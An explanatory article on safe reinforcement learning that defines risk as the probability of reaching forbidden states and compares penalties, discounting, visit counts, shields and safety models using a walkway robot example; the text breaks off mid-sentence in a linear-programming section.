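# Risk as the probability of reaching forbidden states in safe reinforcement learning with a known or partly known model

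## Background: learning by trial and error with forbidden states

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. It suits control problems, such as steering a robot or running a refinery, where nobody can write down the right action for every situation in advance. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which some outcomes are unacceptable however much reward they bring. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the field's goal as maximising cumulative reward while satisfying safety constraints during both training and deployment.

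In one branch of safe reinforcement learning, the designer declares certain states forbidden, such as a robot lying at the foot of the stairs or a reactor above its pressure limit, and sets a maximum probability of ever reaching one. That probability comes from a complete or partial mathematical model of the system, while the program still learns from experience how to collect reward. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace this combination to two research communities. Artificial intelligence researchers mostly worked on maximising reward, while safety constraints were mostly studied in formal verification, the field that proves properties of systems mathematically.

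### States, actions and reward

The usual way to describe such a task is as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP specifies the states the system can be in, the actions available in each state, and the transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each possible next state from every pair of state and action. It also assigns a reward to each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. A state that includes only a moving robot's position usually violates this assumption, because the robot's next position also depends on its speed. A state that includes both position and speed may satisfy it.

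A policy is a rule for choosing actions that may involve chance and may depend on the past. A run, also called an episode, follows a policy from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out.

The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting therefore favours reaching the reward in fewer steps.

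The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent with the Q-values of the best policy can act well without knowing anything else about the system, by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Q-learning is a way to find those numbers by trial. The program keeps a table of guesses. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it corrects one entry:

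$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The bracket is the difference between the value estimated from the latest step and the value in the table, and the learning rate η sets how much of that difference to add to the table. *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with three cells in a row and an exit at each end, where only the lower exit gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, η = 1 and a table of zeros, the first run that reaches the lower exit sets the entry for "down" in the third cell to 1. The next run sets "down" in the second cell to 0.9, and the one after that sets "down" in the first cell to 0.81. If the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rate shrinks suitably, the table converges to the correct values. The first condition matters for safety because it requires the learner to try even the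 actions that end in an accident.

### Learning from experience and planning with a model

The Q-learning update does not use the transition probabilities. The program never estimates how likely a given next state is, and learns only from the one that occurred. Such methods are called model-free. Planning starts from known transition probabilities and rewards. If there are few enough states to fit in a table, a computer can work out the best policy before the machine moves, by repeatedly averaging over all possible next states. Model-based reinforcement learning estimates the probabilities and rewards from data and then plans with the estimates. It normally alternates between estimation and planning, because a plan may lead into states that the data do not cover, where the model's predictions are unreliable.

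Model-free methods need a lot of experience. The examples in *Reinforcement Learning* include Atari-playing agents that needed millions of video frames, or many days of play, to reach a level that people reach in minutes, and an OpenAI robot hand that took 100 years of simulated practice to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Planning needs a model, which somebody has to supply, and its tables become unmanageably large when a state consists of several quantities, because the number of states is the product of the number of values each quantity can take.

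Work on forbidden states tends to treat safety and reward separately. Brorholt and colleagues propose an algorithm that counts the transitions it observes, builds a model from the counts, and uses the model to judge which actions are safe enough. It uses ordinary Q-learning to learn which actions earn reward, so it is model-based for safety and model-free for reward. *RECREG* (2026) includes a setting in which the designer knows the transition probabilities exactly but knows nothing about the rewards. The safety constraint can then hold from the first step of training, which is impossible for a method that has to discover danger by experience.

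### Why trial and error is dangerous

A learner that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never find out that another is better, so nearly all methods add some exploration. The simplest method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with probability ε and the one rated highest otherwise. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the learner takes the lower-rated action on 5 per cent of its steps. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most exploration rules ignore the risk of an action, and that random exploration can injure the learner or whatever is near it. In the fifth run of the three-cell illustration, the learner leaves by the wrong exit and collects nothing, but if there had been a cliff at that end, the learner would have discovered it by stepping off.

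More experience prevents only some of these accidents. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) distinguish accidents caused by the learner's ignorance from those caused by chance in the environment. If a building is predictable, a hole in the floor endangers a robot only until it learns where the hole is, though it may fall in while exploring. A wet floor on which the robot sometimes slips remains dangerous even when the robot knows all about it, because exploration doesn't change the chance of slipping.

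Violations during training matter when a machine learns in the real world. When a program trains in a simulator, often only the finished policy matters, provided the simulator is accurate, and somebody must vouch for that accuracy. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) counts violations during training as well as those of the final policy, and notes that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, typically cannot rule out unsafe policies along the way. It also shows that an agent can avoid failure without learning its task. In a small island world where stepping into water counts as failure, an agent that learned from reward alone soon stopped exploring and moved back and forth between two squares, avoiding the water but never reaching the goal. A second agent, which also received its distance from the nearest water, explored much more of the island. Information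 about danger can therefore help an agent with its task as well as help it avoid failure.

Gathering data first and building the safety model afterwards does not help either. Brorholt and colleagues point out that nothing protects the machine while it gathers the data.

### Two meanings of risk

In this branch of the field, the risk of a policy is the probability that a run under it reaches a forbidden state at least once. The word has other meanings in much of the literature. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues mapped 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning and found no general definition. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) lists minimising the variance of returns and bounding the probability of catastrophic failure as alternative formulations.

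The more common approach measures risk by how much the return varies or how low it can fall. García and Fernández reproduce a 1994 example by Matthias Heger that compares two policies. The first has an expected return of 311 + 2γ, but its return can be as low as 44 + 2γ. The second always returns 310 + 2γ. A designer who cares only about the average would choose the first, while a cautious designer would give up one unit of average return and choose the second. This is a sensible way to think about money, but the example involves no damage and no forbidden states.

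In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011, first published in 2005), Geibel and Wysotzki argue for defining risk as the probability of reaching a forbidden state. They use the example of a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure passes a threshold. The return is the plant's yield, so including the explosion in it would mean expressing lost lives in units of product, which they find inappropriate. They also show that variability can be a bad guide to danger. In their grid-world experiments, a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goal as fast as possible. Similarly, a robot that drives off the same ledge on every run has a return that never varies and a risk of 1.

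If the designer attaches a large negative reward to the forbidden states, the best policy will generally avoid them. But as Geibel and Wysotzki note, the probability of an accident under that policy remains unknown, and no particular penalty corresponds in any obvious way to "at most one run in a hundred". When the requirement is a probability, it is more natural to state it as one, as recent work does. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seeks to maximise expected discounted reward while keeping the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps at or below a fixed bound.

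The bound on the probability of reaching a forbidden state is seldom zero. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) observe that absolute safety is impossible in many settings. In such settings, a rule against every action with any chance of leading to a forbidden state may leave the machine with almost no allowed actions.

### A robot on a walkway

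A small example has all of these features. A robot must cross a narrow walkway made of two cells. It starts in cell 1, moves on to cell 2, and from there reaches the goal. Falling off is forbidden. In each cell the robot has two actions, with the following probabilities:

| Action | Advances | Stays in the cell | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Slow | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

Both the goal and the fall end the run. The MDP therefore has four states: cell 1, cell 2, the goal and the fall. Only the fall is forbidden. The Markov assumption holds because the chance of falling from cell 2 does not depend on how the robot crossed cell 1. Any reward that favours early arrival will work. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Crossing in two steps then gives a return of 0.9, and crossing in three gives 0.81.

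The risk limit, the largest risk the user accepts for the whole crossing, is 0.07. A single action, even the fast one, has a risk below this limit, but the robot has two cells to cross. Moving slowly can also add risk, because a robot that stays where it is must act again and could fall on each new attempt. No policy has zero risk, since both actions can end in a fall. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose risk is at most 0.07, and to keep the robot within that limit while it is still learning.

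Turning such a limit into a working controller takes several steps. The designer first decides which states the limit forbids, how many steps it covers, and how much risk is acceptable. The next step is to build a model, which can leave out a good deal. The safety-relevant model in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, keeps the states and the possible transitions but drops the rewards. If the model also includes the transition probabilities, the designer can compute the risk of each action and add a shield, a component that limits which actions the learner may take. Small risks can add up over a run, so the controller also has to keep the total within the limit. The walkway example gives the probabilities, but in practice they often come from data, and the designer then needs bounds on the risk instead of exact figures. Where the states are continuous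 or too numerous to list, the designer may have to use estimates instead of bounds. Finally, the designer checks that a limit that holds in the model also holds for the real machine.

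## Stating the risk: which states, over what time, with what limit

A risk limit such as the walkway's 0.07 has no definite meaning until the designer has settled what it applies to. Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, introduced the probability of reaching a forbidden state as a measure of risk, and Geibel and Wysotzki, who call such states error states, kept it in 2005. If Φ is the set of forbidden states and x₀, x₁, x₂, … are the states of a run under policy π, the risk from state s is

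$$\rho^\pi(s) = P\bigl(x_i \in \Phi \text{ for some } i \ge 0 \;\big|\; x_0 = s\bigr)$$

Every run that reaches a forbidden state counts equally toward the risk, no matter when it gets there or how long it stays. A forbidden state has risk 1 by definition, and a goal state that ends the run has risk 0.

### The risk as a sum of costs

Reinforcement learning methods estimate expected sums of rewards, and a probability over whole runs does not look like one. Geibel and Wysotzki turned it into one with a small change to the model:

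1. Add an extra state η that the system can never leave, and let every action in a forbidden state lead to η.
2. Charge a cost of 1 for the step from a forbidden state to η, and 0 for every other step.
3. A run that reaches a forbidden state pays 1 on its next step. It then stays in η and never pays again, so its total cost is exactly 1. A run that never reaches a forbidden state has a total cost of 0.
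4. The expected value of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 equals the probability that it is 1.

If c_t is the cost of step t, it follows that

$$\rho^\pi(s) = E_\pi\Bigl[\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} c_t \;\Big|\; x_0 = s\Bigr]$$

The risk has the form of a return with a discount factor of 1, so any method that estimates values, including Q-learning, can also estimate the risk, using a second table beside the one for reward.

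Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time*, use a variant that suits tasks with a goal. A run ends when it reaches a goal state or a forbidden state, and the risk is the probability that it ends in a forbidden one. They write this risk as the expected sum of κ(x, a) over the run, where κ(x, a) is the probability that action a in state x leads directly into a forbidden state. On the walkway, κ is 0.05 for the fast action and 0.01 for the slow one. If a robot always moves fast, cell 1 adds 0.05 to its risk. The robot reaches cell 2 with probability 0.95, so cell 2 adds 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The total is 0.0975, which is above the limit of 0.07. With a known model, a learner can count κ for every action it takes, without having to wait for a fall.

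Mazumdar and colleagues assume that every run ends within some known number of steps. The walkway satisfies this only approximately because a slow robot can stay in place any number of times, though the chance that it does so ten times in a row is about 1 in 10,000.

### A penalty does not set the risk

It would be simpler to subtract something from the reward for each fall and let ordinary reinforcement learning do the rest. Geibel and Wysotzki's objection, that a penalty does not correspond to any particular probability, is easy to check on the walkway. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy depends on the penalty as follows:

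| Penalty for a fall | Best policy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Fast in both cells | 0.098 |
| 0.68 to 0.81 | Slow in cell 1, fast in cell 2 | 0.066 |
| Above 0.82 | Slow in both cells | 0.033 |

A designer with a limit of 0.07 wants the policy in the middle row, which is within the limit and gets the robot across sooner than the slow policy. Getting it requires a penalty between 0.68 and 0.81, but the designer can't work out that range from the limit alone. If the goal were worth 10, the same risk would require a penalty between about 6.8 and 8.1. The designer also can't read the risk from the learner's value table afterwards, because the table mixes reward and penalty.

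Choosing the weight of a safety penalty is also difficult with real robots. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to squat without letting its body drop below 0.4 metres. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, did about as well as their constrained method when its safety penalty had the right weight. But that weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. When they trained a small drone to avoid obstacles, larger penalties made PPO's training unstable, though they say more careful tuning might have helped.

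### Counting visits and discounting them

Most work on constrained reinforcement learning does limit a separate safety cost, but often a different one. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common constraints, several of which are easy to mistake for a risk limit. One limits the expected number of steps that a run spends in forbidden states. A run with at least one visit has a count of at least 1, so

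$$P\bigl(x_t \in \Phi \text{ for some } t\bigr) \;\le\; E\bigl[\text{number of steps } t \text{ with } x_t \in \Phi\bigr]$$

The average number of visits to forbidden states per run can be much larger than the risk, which is the probability that a run reaches a forbidden state at all. An average of one visit per run gives a risk of 0.1 if one run in ten makes ten visits and the others make none, but a risk of 1 if every run makes exactly one visit.

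Because of the inequality, a limit of 0.01 on expected visits guarantees a risk of at most 0.01, but it also rejects some policies that a risk limit of 0.01 would accept. The humanoid's policy acts 50 times a second, so if its body stays too low for one second, that counts as 50 visits. The limit on expected visits would permit this in only one run in 5,000, while the risk limit would permit it in one run in 100. The difference disappears when a forbidden state ends the run, as the fall does on the walkway, because each run can then include at most one visit.

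There are still practical reasons to count visits. Wachi and colleagues write that a problem that constrains the probability itself is quite challenging to solve directly, and that most earlier work uses approximations or extra assumptions. Mestres and colleagues extended their theory to probability constraints but found that training on the probability itself tended to stall, possibly because each run then yields so little information. In their experiments, they trained with a cost based on visits and reported the share of episodes with at least one violation.

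Discounting distorts the risk in the opposite direction. With a discount factor of 0.9, a failure at step 20 counts as 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12 of a failure. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) relates discounted sums to runs of random length. A factor of 0.9 corresponds to a run that stops with probability 0.1 after each step, and only about 12 per cent of such runs reach step 20. This may suit a machine that does stop at random, but for a robot that always finishes its route, it leaves out most of the risk in the later part.

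Mestres and colleagues worked out how much a discount can weaken a guarantee. Suppose a run has T + 1 steps, and the designer limits discounted visits in a way that would keep the risk at or below δ if there were no discounting. With a discount factor γ, the guarantee becomes

$$\rho \;\le\; \delta \cdot \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}$$

The humanoid's ten-second episodes have 500 steps. For δ = 0.01, a discount factor of 0.999 raises the guaranteed bound to 0.013, which most designers would accept. A factor of 0.99, which is common for rewards, raises it to about 0.30. The bound assumes the worst case, in which every violation comes at the end of the episode, and a stricter limit can compensate for the increase. Mestres and colleagues kept the factor below 1 because it worked better in practice.

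The discount on the reward need not apply to the risk. Geibel's 2001 formulation combined a discounted value with an undiscounted risk. *RECREG* trains a backup policy to be as safe as possible using eventual discounting, which gives all violating runs the same cost, however late the violation. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) constrains the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a budget. Discounting is harmless under this constraint if the budget is zero and only forbidden states have a cost, because a single visit then exceeds the budget however much its cost is discounted. A larger budget would allow some visits. The policies in that paper may depend on the course of the run as well as on the current state.

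### One step, one run or a whole training period

A limit on each time step is much weaker than the same limit on the whole run. Suppose the system has a 0.01 probability of being in a forbidden state at each of 100 steps. If the same 1 per cent of runs spend all 100 steps in forbidden states, the risk that a run ever enters one is 0.01. If every run makes one visit, with the visits spread evenly over the 100 steps, that risk is 1. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* replaces the constraint on the run with an average over the steps, because the average has the form of a return and ordinary algorithms can optimise it. Meeting the averaged constraint is necessary but not sufficient for a safe run, so the paper adds slack to the constraint to preserve safety up to a chosen horizon.

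Control engineers call a limit on the risk over a whole run a joint chance constraint. Its meaning depends on where the run ends. Over the first two steps, a robot that always moves slowly on the walkway has a risk of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.020. Its risk for the full crossing is 0.033, because the robot is often still on the walkway after two steps. A short horizon therefore favours policies that delay the danger. Mazumdar and colleagues prefer a run that ends at the goal, because a system that satisfies its limit over a fixed horizon may still enter a forbidden state soon afterwards.

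Risk also depends on the starting state. Mazumdar and colleagues limit the risk from one given state, and *RECREG* requires the limit to hold from every possible initial state. Many formulations instead draw the starting state at random and limit the average risk. If 95 per cent of runs begin where the risk is 0.02 and the other 5 per cent begin where it is 0.9, the average is 0.064. This is within the walkway's limit, even though the risk in the second group of runs is far higher. A limit that applies from every state that isn't itself forbidden may be impossible to meet, because even the most careful policy may exceed it from some states.

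Risk also accumulates over training. With a limit of 0.01 per run, a learner that uses the full limit will have about 100 failures in 10,000 training runs and is almost certain to have at least one. To keep the probability of any failure during training near 0.01, the limit per run would have to be about one in a million. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety during learning as keeping the expected cost of every executed policy within a limit. With high probability, this holds for all training episodes at once. Because the guarantee covers expected costs, a particular run under a policy that meets the limit can still exceed it.

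### When failure saves money

A correctly stated limit can still lead to odd behaviour if failed runs have low cost. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, give an example with two actions. One has zero cost and always fails. The other has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the designer minimises expected cost and requires a success probability of at least 0.25, the best policy is to toss a coin between the two actions. This policy deliberately takes the failing action on half of runs, on average, to reduce the expected cost. Its success probability is therefore exactly 0.25, although always taking the other action would raise it to 0.5.

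Schmid and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated delivery robot that had to succeed with probability 0.6 at the lowest possible actuation cost. Under the usual formulation, the robot sometimes abandoned the delivery, which kept the cost of those runs low, and otherwise took a long, safe route. When they changed the objective to include only the cost of successful runs, the average cost of a successful delivery fell from 21.8 to 19.7 over 1,000 simulated runs. Failed runs may now have a high cost, but this hardly matters when failure is irreversible, as in an aeroplane crash, where fuel savings are irrelevant. The usual objective makes sense when savings from failed runs still count, as when an office reaches 26 °C instead of 23 °C on a summer day.

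The robot on the walkway earns a reward only by reaching the goal, so it gains nothing by falling. If the designer instead penalized every step and gave no reward for reaching the goal, falling in cell 1 would end the run with the smallest total penalty, and the risk limit would be the robot's only reason to avoid falling.

### The experiments of 2005

Geibel and Wysotzki tried their definition on two problems, with an algorithm that learns the value and the risk in separate tables. In each state it prefers the action with the best weighted combination

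$$\xi\,V - \rho$$

where V is the value, ρ the risk and ξ ≥ 0 a weight. At ξ = 0 only the risk matters, and as ξ grows the reward matters more. The algorithm searches for a weight that gives a good value while the risk stays within the limit.

If a designer raised the weight ξ gradually from 0 on the walkway, the robot would move slowly in both cells until ξ reached about 1.19, then speed up in cell 2. At about 1.32 it would speed up in cell 1 as well, and its risk would jump from 0.066 to 0.098, so the designer would go back to a smaller weight. The weight is as hard to guess in advance as a penalty, but the learner can use the separate table to find the risk each weight produces.

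When value and risk have the same discount factor, their weighted sum is the value of a single combined reward, as Wachi and colleagues point out, so the standard theory applies. This equivalence fails if the value is discounted but the risk is not. Geibel and Wysotzki describe their algorithm as a heuristic. It is model-free, so it learns the risk by entering error states, and the risk limit applies only to the policy it finds, not to the search.

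The first problem was a 6 by 6 grid with goal and error states. With a risk limit of 0.13, the search ended at a weight of 0.64.

The second was a feed tank upstream of a distillation column. The inflow varies at random, and the controller sets the outflow while keeping the tank within prescribed bounds. Li and colleagues had already solved this as an optimal-control problem with chance constraints, under restrictive assumptions about the model. Geibel and Wysotzki could therefore compare their learned policy with one that was optimal under those assumptions. Unlike the earlier method, learning remained usable when they relaxed some of those assumptions.

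They also tested an older kind of risk parameter, which makes a learner more or less cautious about low returns. Changing it had no useful effect on how often the tank violated its constraints. This is to be expected if the return does not include the violations, because caution about the return is then unrelated to them. The test covered only one plant, but it supports measuring the risk separately.

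The tank also shows why ρ(s) is well defined only if the state satisfies the Markov assumption. A state that included only the time would violate this assumption. There would be no single risk at step 5, because the chance of overflowing depends on the tank's level, and so on how quickly it has drained so far. Adding the level to the state may not be enough if a high inflow at one step makes a high inflow at the next more likely. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore designed the tank's state to include enough of the history to determine the risk.

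### Tasks that never end

The tank and the walkway both have runs that end. A warehouse robot that works day and night may have no natural end, and then even a tiny risk per step becomes a near certainty. With a constant risk of 0.001 per step, the probability of at least one failure within 1,000 steps is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

The risk of reaching a forbidden state is above 0.99 after 5,000 steps. Over an infinite horizon it is 1, even for a policy with a tenth of the risk per step, so a limit on the total risk cannot distinguish the two policies.

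One remedy is to limit the risk over a fixed period, such as a working day. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, instead compare policies by how slowly they fail. Take the matrix of transition probabilities under a fixed policy and delete the rows and columns of the forbidden states. The rows of the remaining matrix P₀ sum to less than 1 wherever the system can leave the safe set. If the row vector μ describes where the system starts and **1** is a column of ones, then

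$$P(\text{no forbidden state in } n \text{ steps}) = \mu\,P_0^{\,n}\,\mathbf{1}$$

For large n, this probability is multiplied by nearly the same factor Λ at every step. Λ, the long-run survival rate per step, is the largest eigenvalue of P₀, which Lin and colleagues call the principal eigenvalue.

Suppose a robot patrols two rooms. In room A it stays with probability 0.1 and moves to B with probability 0.9. In room B it stays with probability 0.1, moves to A with probability 0.88, and falls down the stairs with probability 0.02. The matrix is

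$$P_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.88 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its largest eigenvalue is about 0.990. The robot spends roughly half its time in the dangerous room, so it loses about 1 per cent of its survival chance per step, and it has a 36 per cent chance of lasting 100 steps. A policy that kept it in room A for longer would have a higher Λ.

*Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) had already used this eigenvalue to rank strategies over long finite horizons. The best stationary strategy has the smallest eigenvalue if the goal is to reach the deleted state, and the largest if that state is forbidden.

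Lin and colleagues split control between an emergency controller and a regular one. The emergency controller maximises the survival rate, assuming that the regular controller takes whatever action is worst for safety. The regular controller minimises the average cost of the task. Both use a form of Q-learning, but the emergency controller learns faster, so its policy is nearly fixed while the regular controller learns. The regular controller also uses transition probabilities conditioned on the system surviving indefinitely. Like Schmid and colleagues' objective, this ignores the costs of failed runs.

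This approach doesn't let the user set a risk limit. It first maximizes the survival rate and only then optimizes performance, so the user can't accept slightly more risk in exchange for much better performance. The eigenvalue also leaves out the starting state and the first few steps, which may be the most dangerous.

Lin and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 5 by 5 grid with three unsafe cells and on a simulated car task that they reduced to 169 safe states and a single unsafe state. They trained with 100 random seeds and evaluated each policy, without exploration, for up to 60 decisions. Their method never entered an unsafe state in either task and often reached the goal. Two earlier methods, RCRL and RESPO, reached the goal less often and had high violation probabilities.

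The design of the tasks explains much of the perfect record. In both tasks, the emergency controller could choose a mode called "Shield", which blocks any move into an unsafe state, so a survival rate of exactly 1 was possible from the start. The algorithm only had to learn when to switch that mode on. The comparison is still informative because the other two methods had the same option and used it less well. But it does not show how the algorithm performs where every action carries some risk, as on the walkway. The figures also exclude violations during training, when the learner took a random action with probability 0.1. The car task also falls outside the convergence theory, which requires that every safe state be reachable from every other without leaving the safe set.

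### Rules about sequences of events

So far we have treated each state as either forbidden or not, but many safety rules concern the order of events. A hospital robot may enter both the waste room and the operating theatre, but it must not go from the waste room to the theatre without being disinfected. We can't tell from the robot's position alone whether it has broken this rule.

*RECREG* deals with such rules by adding a finite automaton to the state. An automaton is a small machine with a fixed number of conditions and a table that determines how each event changes the condition. The hospital rule needs three:

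- "Clean" is the initial condition, and a visit to the waste room changes it to "contaminated".
- "Contaminated" changes back to "clean" in the disinfection room, and to "violated" in the operating theatre.
- "Violated" is permanent.

Combining the robot's MDP with the automaton gives a product MDP, in which each state is a pair of the robot's position and the automaton's condition. The robot's actions change the position with the same probabilities as before, and the table then determines the new condition. The forbidden states are all pairs whose condition is "violated". The probability of breaking the rule equals the probability of reaching one of these states, so the definition of risk and its cost formulation still apply unchanged.

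The addition also makes better policies possible, because the robot's actions can depend on whether it is contaminated as well as on its position. In the corridor outside the operating theatre, the robot can enter the theatre if it is clean and turn back if it is contaminated, whereas a policy based only on position must treat both cases the same way. Schmid and colleagues use the simplest version of this idea for systems that can leave their unsafe states. They add one binary variable that records whether the run has ever been in an unsafe state.

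The method covers every rule whose violations an automaton can recognise after finitely many events. It does not cover "the robot must eventually return to its charger", because at any moment the robot might still return later. The number of states grows with each rule, since each position can occur with each of the rule's conditions. Forty rooms and three conditions make 120 states, and adding a second rule with three conditions would make 360.

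## Deciding what the model must contain, and why it serves only the risk analysis

Forty rooms and two rules already make 360 states, and a model that also tracks everything that earns reward grows much faster. The usual approach avoids this growth by using a model only to analyse risk and learning about reward from experience. The model can then be a safety model, which contains states, actions, transition probabilities and labels for the forbidden states, but leaves out rewards and anything that matters only for reward.

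### What the safety model can leave out

Suppose ten coins lie on the walkway, and the robot earns a reward for each one it picks up. A model of the whole task must record which coins are left, because the robot can't collect the same coin twice, so it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of each cell. The chance of falling is the same in every version of a given cell, so a safety model can treat them as a single state.

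More generally, a designer can merge two states s and t without changing their minimum risk if both are forbidden or neither is, and if for every action a and every group C of merged states

$$\sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid s, a) \;=\; \sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid t, a)$$

In words, for each action and each group, the chance of moving into that group must be the same from either state. The coins meet this condition, but a heavy parcel that makes the robot more likely to slip does not, even if the designer included the parcel only as a source of reward.

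A model used only for risk analysis can be far smaller than the full model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) studied the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects coins in a maze while avoiding ghosts. For one maze, the full model has about 10⁵⁰ states. The safety model has about 10¹², because it includes only the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and whose turn it is to move. Each coin doubles the number of states in the full model, so about 126 coins would account for the difference.

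Even so, 10¹² states were too many to analyse at once. Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead, ignored ghosts that were too far away to arrive in that time, and split the calculation into pieces of about a million states. The largest maze still took about six hours on one processor core. They also estimated the ghosts' behaviour from games in smaller mazes, so their safety model didn't rest purely on prior knowledge. The coins are irrelevant to safety only if collecting them doesn't change the danger from the ghosts. In the original arcade game, a few large pellets make the ghosts harmless for several seconds, so a safety model of that version would have to include those pellets.

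Leaving reward out of the model can also exclude some good policies. A robot on an otherwise safe floor might take a risk of 0.14 to fetch a valuable parcel that turns up on half of all runs, giving it an overall risk of 0.07. A shield based on a model without parcels doesn't distinguish runs with a parcel from runs without one, so it has to hold the robot to 0.07 in both, and the robot must leave some parcels behind. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every policy their shield allows is safe in the full system, even when the shield uses only a simplified state. Their proof that the shield also loses almost no reward requires each history in the simplified model to correspond to only one history in the full system, which isn't true in the parcel example.

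### Unknown rewards and a limit from the first step

Another reason for the division is that the rewards may be unknown, as in *RECREG*. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (2015) first computes a set of safe choices and then uses reinforcement learning to find the lowest-cost behaviour among them. If the designer knew all probabilities and costs beforehand, multi-objective model checking, which analyses several requirements on one model, could solve the whole problem.

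This reason often doesn't apply, because designers usually write the reward themselves. In the Pac-Man experiments, each coin added 10 points, each step subtracted 1, winning added 500, and being caught subtracted 500. Jansen and colleagues note that, with these rewards known, only the number of coin combinations prevented them from computing the best safe policy directly. Unknown rewards are a better argument when the reward depends on other people, such as customers whose orders a delivery robot can't foresee.

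A stronger reason is that the limit must hold from the first step of training. Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017) state in *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies* that nobody can ensure any constraint during exploration without some information about the environment. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows only the safety dynamics and prove that their learner stays within the limit during and after training.

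Their guarantee also leaves the designer free to choose the learning algorithm and to replace it later without repeating the safety analysis. The shield turns the task into a new MDP that contains only sufficiently safe choices, and any standard algorithm can then learn to maximize reward in it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) adds that an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges behind a shield, as long as the shield doesn't change. The adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues changes as data come in, so this argument doesn't cover it.

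### Pessimism about risk and optimism about reward

The remaining reason is that a planner tends to choose options whose value the model overestimates. Suppose it compares ten equally good routes, and its estimate of each route's value is off by up to 0.1 in either direction. It will choose the route with the highest estimate, which is probably an overestimate, so the errors don't cancel out. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* mentions that Dyna-Q, a version of Q-learning that also practises on steps simulated with a model, is known to perform poorly when the model is too favourable.

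Using the model only for risk does not remove the problem, because a shield based on best-guess probabilities will tend to allow the actions whose risk the model underestimates. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) compared such a shield with one that assumes the worst probabilities consistent with the data. With small and moderate amounts of data, the best-guess shield frequently earned a high reward but often missed the required level of safety. The pessimistic shield met the requirement whenever it could be built, but it earned less with little data and could not be built with very little.

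The robot's protection comes from the pessimism, and the division of labour lets the designer be pessimistic about risk without being pessimistic about reward. Pessimism about risk gives the upper bound that a risk limit requires, whereas a learner that expects little reward from unfamiliar actions may never try them. Many learning algorithms are therefore optimistic about whatever they haven't yet tried. Mazumdar and colleagues base their algorithm on this principle, and point out that optimism alone does not guarantee that the safety constraint is met. A single model could serve both purposes, but the designer would have to use it to make pessimistic estimates of risk and optimistic estimates of reward.

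### Planning everything from a complete model

If the designer knows all the transition probabilities and rewards, there may be no need to learn anything. The standard method is linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints. The variables are the expected numbers of times that a run takes each action in each state. For the walkway there are four, such as x₁F for the fast action in cell 1 and x₂S for the slow action in cell 2. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 10 and each step costs 1, without discounting. The program is to maximise

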